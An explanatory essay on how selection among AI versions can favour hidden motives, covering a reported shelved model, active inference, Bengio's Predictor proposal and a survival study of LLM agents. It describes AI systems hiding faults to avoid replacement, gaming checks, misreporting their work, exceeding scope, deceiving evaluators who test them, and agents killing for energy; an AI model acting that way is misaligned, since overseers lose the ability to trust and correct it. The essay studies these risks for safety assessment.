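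The 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model in which a pattern inside an AI system, such as a habit or a motive, spreads if it causes behaviour that leads to the pattern being selected. The model doesn't require an inner search. Selection can happen through reward or through a developer choosing between versions of the system.

Suppose a company tests several versions of a programming assistant and keeps those that repair the most bugs. Very different patterns could lead to the same repairs:

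| What drives the assistant | In the company's tests | Where nobody checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| A liking for programs that work | Repairs the bug | Repairs the bug |
| A habit of satisfying whatever check is in place | Repairs the bug | May leave the bug |
| A wish to stay in use | Repairs the bug | May hide faults that would get it replaced |
| Many separate habits learned from familiar bugs | Repairs the bug | Repairs familiar bugs and fails on strange ones |

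The tests favour all of these patterns equally, and none needs a reward function. A wish to stay in use is the closest to a survival drive, and it does well because the company chooses what stays in use.

Patterns that do equally well in the tests aren't necessarily equally likely, because a pattern has to arise before selection can favour it. A system can probably learn many small habits more easily than it can form a wish to stay in use and work out how to satisfy it. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which motives the tests would fail to remove than for predicting which ones a system will have.

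### When developers keep the best version

Developers often train several versions of a system with different random starting weights, data or settings, and keep the one that scores highest. This is selection even if none of the versions has a reward function.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve. The best of ten versions will then be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. Now suppose the versions also differ in a trait that nobody measures, such as a readiness to carry on without asking permission, and that the trait has a correlation of 0.5 with the score. If the relationship is linear, the expected trait of the chosen version is

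0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77

standard deviations above the mean. If the trait also follows a bell curve, the chosen version will have more of it than average about four times out of five. This rise corresponds to the covariance term in the Price equation.

Comparing more versions makes the effect larger, but slowly:

| Versions compared | Average score of the best | Average rise in the unmeasured trait |
|---|---|---|
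| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Repeating the choice can matter much more. The next table shows the expected value of the trait in the version chosen each round if a developer picks the best of ten every time, assuming that each round brings the same amount of new variation and the correlation stays at 0.5.

| Where the next round's versions start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
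|---|---|---|---|
| Back at the original average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Halfway between the original average and the chosen version | 0.77 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| At the chosen version | 0.77 | 1.54 | 3.85 |

The trait accumulates only if later versions inherit it, if they vary again, and if versions with more of it still tend to score higher. Inheritance is likely when developers continue training the chosen network or use its outputs to train the next one. If they start again from random weights with the same method and data, they lose whatever the chosen version had by luck. Selection also stops once every version gets the maximum score, because developers can no longer use the score to choose between them.

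Developers can test for an unwanted trait, but choosing versions by their test results also selects for anything else that helps them pass. Suppose the score on an honesty test depends equally on two unrelated traits: how honest a version is and how well it recognises that it is being tested. Each trait then has a correlation of about 0.71 with the score, so the highest scorer of ten versions will, on average, be about 1.09 standard deviations above the mean in both honesty and recognising tests.

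OpenAI made this kind of choice in September 2026, when it scrapped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking.

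Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. It had also improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, and Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Finishing tasks and exceeding scope may be correlated traits, because the same persistence could lead to both. One model is too little evidence to establish a correlation, but a company that tested only for finished tasks would have preferred this version.

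A rejected version may still have successors. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, and the work could shape later versions of GPT-6. Whether selection accumulates in this case depends on what those versions inherit. Release decisions also don't remove models that a company uses internally. Mint reports that many of the known security incidents with AI agents involved OpenAI models that the company never planned to release.

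### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, is one way to design an agent without a conventional reward function. The agent has a generative model of how its situation changes and what it will observe. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes the approach as unifying perception, action and learning without explicit rewards or value functions. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for robots because a reward function that works in every condition a robot will meet is hard to specify. In place of the reward, the designer gives the agent a preference model p̂(x), which defines how probable each situation x should be.

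The agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy. In a common formulation, this is

G(plan) = KL[q(x | plan) ‖ p̂(x)] + ambiguity

where q is the agent's forecast of what will happen under the plan, KL measures how far the forecast is from the preferences, and ambiguity is how uninformative its observations are likely to be. Suppose the creature on the grid prefers to be fed 90% of the time and can always tell whether it is fed, so that ambiguity is zero.

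| Chance of being fed under the plan | Expected free energy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 0.11 |

This creature would rather be fed 80% of the time than always, because 80% is closer to the pattern it expects, whereas a creature with a reward for being fed would choose the plan that feeds it every time. Active inference therefore differs from reward maximisation, and an agent that aims for a range of outcomes may be less inclined to pursue extreme ones.

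But a designer has still specified what the agent should bring about. p̂ serves as a reward function, since it gives each situation a number and directs the agent. The agent is also openly goal-directed. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes active inference as reasoning backwards from preferred outcomes to the policies most likely to produce them. According to *Distributional Active Inference*, most practical versions use a learned world model and often plan ahead. Such an agent does far more optimising than a creature with only reflexes, whether or not its designers use the word "reward".

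Selection can also change what the preferences mean. If engineers try many versions of p̂ and keep the one that makes the robot perform best, they may keep preferences that, like the evaluators in Batali and Grundy's experiment, compensate for errors in the robot's world model. Those preferences could produce different behaviour if somebody later corrected the model.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

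The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose leaving out goals as well as rewards. Their "Scientist AI" would answer questions about the world with probabilities instead of acting in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of its central part, the Predictor. The Predictor is trained to give the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and a fixed collection of data. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to do with the answers and withholds any whose release would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much.

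Under this proposal, nothing in the training process, including selection between saved versions of the network, may depend on the actual, predicted or desired consequences of using the Predictor's answers. This rule is stricter than a ban on reward functions, and developers need it even when they care only about accuracy.

For example, suppose two versions forecast whether there will be a bank run, in which savers rush to withdraw their money. One gives a probability of 50%, and a run happens half the time. The other announces 90%, which frightens savers so much that a run happens 90% of the time. The average squared error is 0.25 for the first version and 0.09 for the second. A developer who kept the more accurate one would have selected a system that causes bank runs, though nobody rewarded it for doing so. Under the rule, developers would compare the versions on fixed data that the forecasts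 can't affect.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the target. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the conclusion depends on whether R and C are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

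The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot and has to misjudge 100 dangerous moments for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could have a common cause. If one Predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it misjudge all these moments, R would be at least about one in a million.

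A mesa-optimiser inside the Predictor would be one such common cause. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to keep up a pattern of wrong answers, which training penalises, or reveal itself in the system's explanations. They add that nothing in training would favour it for causing harm. This gives good reason to expect a smaller C than in systems that learn from the effects of their actions, but it doesn't establish how rare such flaws are to begin with.

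The formal rule also covers only one training run. Records of what happened after people used one Predictor may enter the next one's training data. A laboratory could also follow the rule in every run and still abandon a line of Predictors because customers disliked their forecasts. This would go against the proposal's stated aim of not letting outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors, but the rule would not prevent it, because it governs training and not business decisions.

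The questions people ask can also reintroduce agency. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an action plan could bring back dangerous subgoals even without a reward function, because picking plans likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. They propose further safeguards, such as asking what would happen if the system's answer had no effect on the world.

### Survival behaviour copied from people

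The Scientist AI would store most text as a record that somebody wrote it, partly because a system that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for such drives in eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study used a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that compete for resources. The agents lived on a 30 by 30 grid and used energy at every step. Each could move, stay, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these options and the rule that an agent without energy would die, but no instruction to survive.

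In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In some trials, the prompt also said that the agent was a player in a simulation game. In another test, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north. The path either was safe or crossed a poison zone, and the prompt warned that stepping on poison would soon kill the agent. The table shows how often agents attacked in the first test and followed the instruction in the second.

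| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
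| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

The percentages and the spread of the results are consistent with six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's fall from 83.3% to 16.7% would be a fall from five attacks in six trials to one, which is suggestive but could be chance. The effect of the poison is better supported, since it would have lowered compliance across all eight models from 45 of 48 trials to 31.

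Masumori and Ikegami refer to genuine survival instincts, but the models didn't behave as if they had one stable drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83.3% of trials under the standard prompt. Models may also have avoided the poison for the sake of the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure.

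The agents' behaviour didn't evolve in the simulation. All the agents in a run used the same language model, whose weights never changed, so an agent that lived longer had no advantage it could pass on. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the human text that the models learned from, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. On this explanation, the models imitated behaviour that evolution had produced in people. The experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the tuning that companies do afterwards, because every model it tested had been tuned.

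An agent can act to survive because of what it has read, even if nobody rewarded it for surviving and none of its less cautious relatives died out. This gives designers another reason not to rely on the absence of a reward to prevent such behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that survival pressure could help to align AI if agents that respect society's values get more resources and support. That would work only while agents did better by respecting those values than by pretending to. In the food game, grabbers replaced sharers even though everyone ended up worse off.

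### What to ask about a reward-free system

Suppose a company sells warehouse robots and says they are safe because they have no reward function. Each robot backs away from collisions by reflex and learns to predict collisions and avoid them early. An assessor should first ask what gets copied. If every new robot starts with the same factory settings, whatever one robot learns disappears with it. If the company copies the settings of its best robots to the rest of the fleet, learned behaviour becomes heritable. The assessor should also check more than the network's weights, because companies reuse training data, prompts, stored memories and design methods as well.

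The next step is to find out how the robots differ. Selection can't act on identical robots, but robots that learn in different warehouses will soon differ, and so will versions that engineers train on different data. If the company has recorded only delivery times and collisions, it won't know whether the robots also differ in how they respond to being switched off.

The assessor then has to find out what determines which copies are kept. The official tests are only one factor, because customers also cancel contracts and engineers abandon versions that are hard to work with. If the company keeps the robots that report the fewest collisions, it will favour careful robots but also robots with faulty collision sensors. The assessor should look for traits like this that could improve a robot's chance of being kept, measure them separately, and check whether they increase from one version to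 the next.

Finally, the assessor should ask what a robot can predict and compare. A robot that uses prediction only to trigger a reflex early may have an unwanted tendency, but it can't work out new ways to satisfy it. If the robot compares plans, it must rank them by some quantity, even if the company doesn't call that quantity a reward. The assessor can try to find the quantity and alter it, as researchers altered the Sokoban agent's plans. The assessor can also test whether the robot has a preference about staying in use by telling it, in some trials, that finishing the job will lead to its replacement. If it then works more slowly or hides its results, the company can't dismiss the problem by pointing out that the robot has no reward function.
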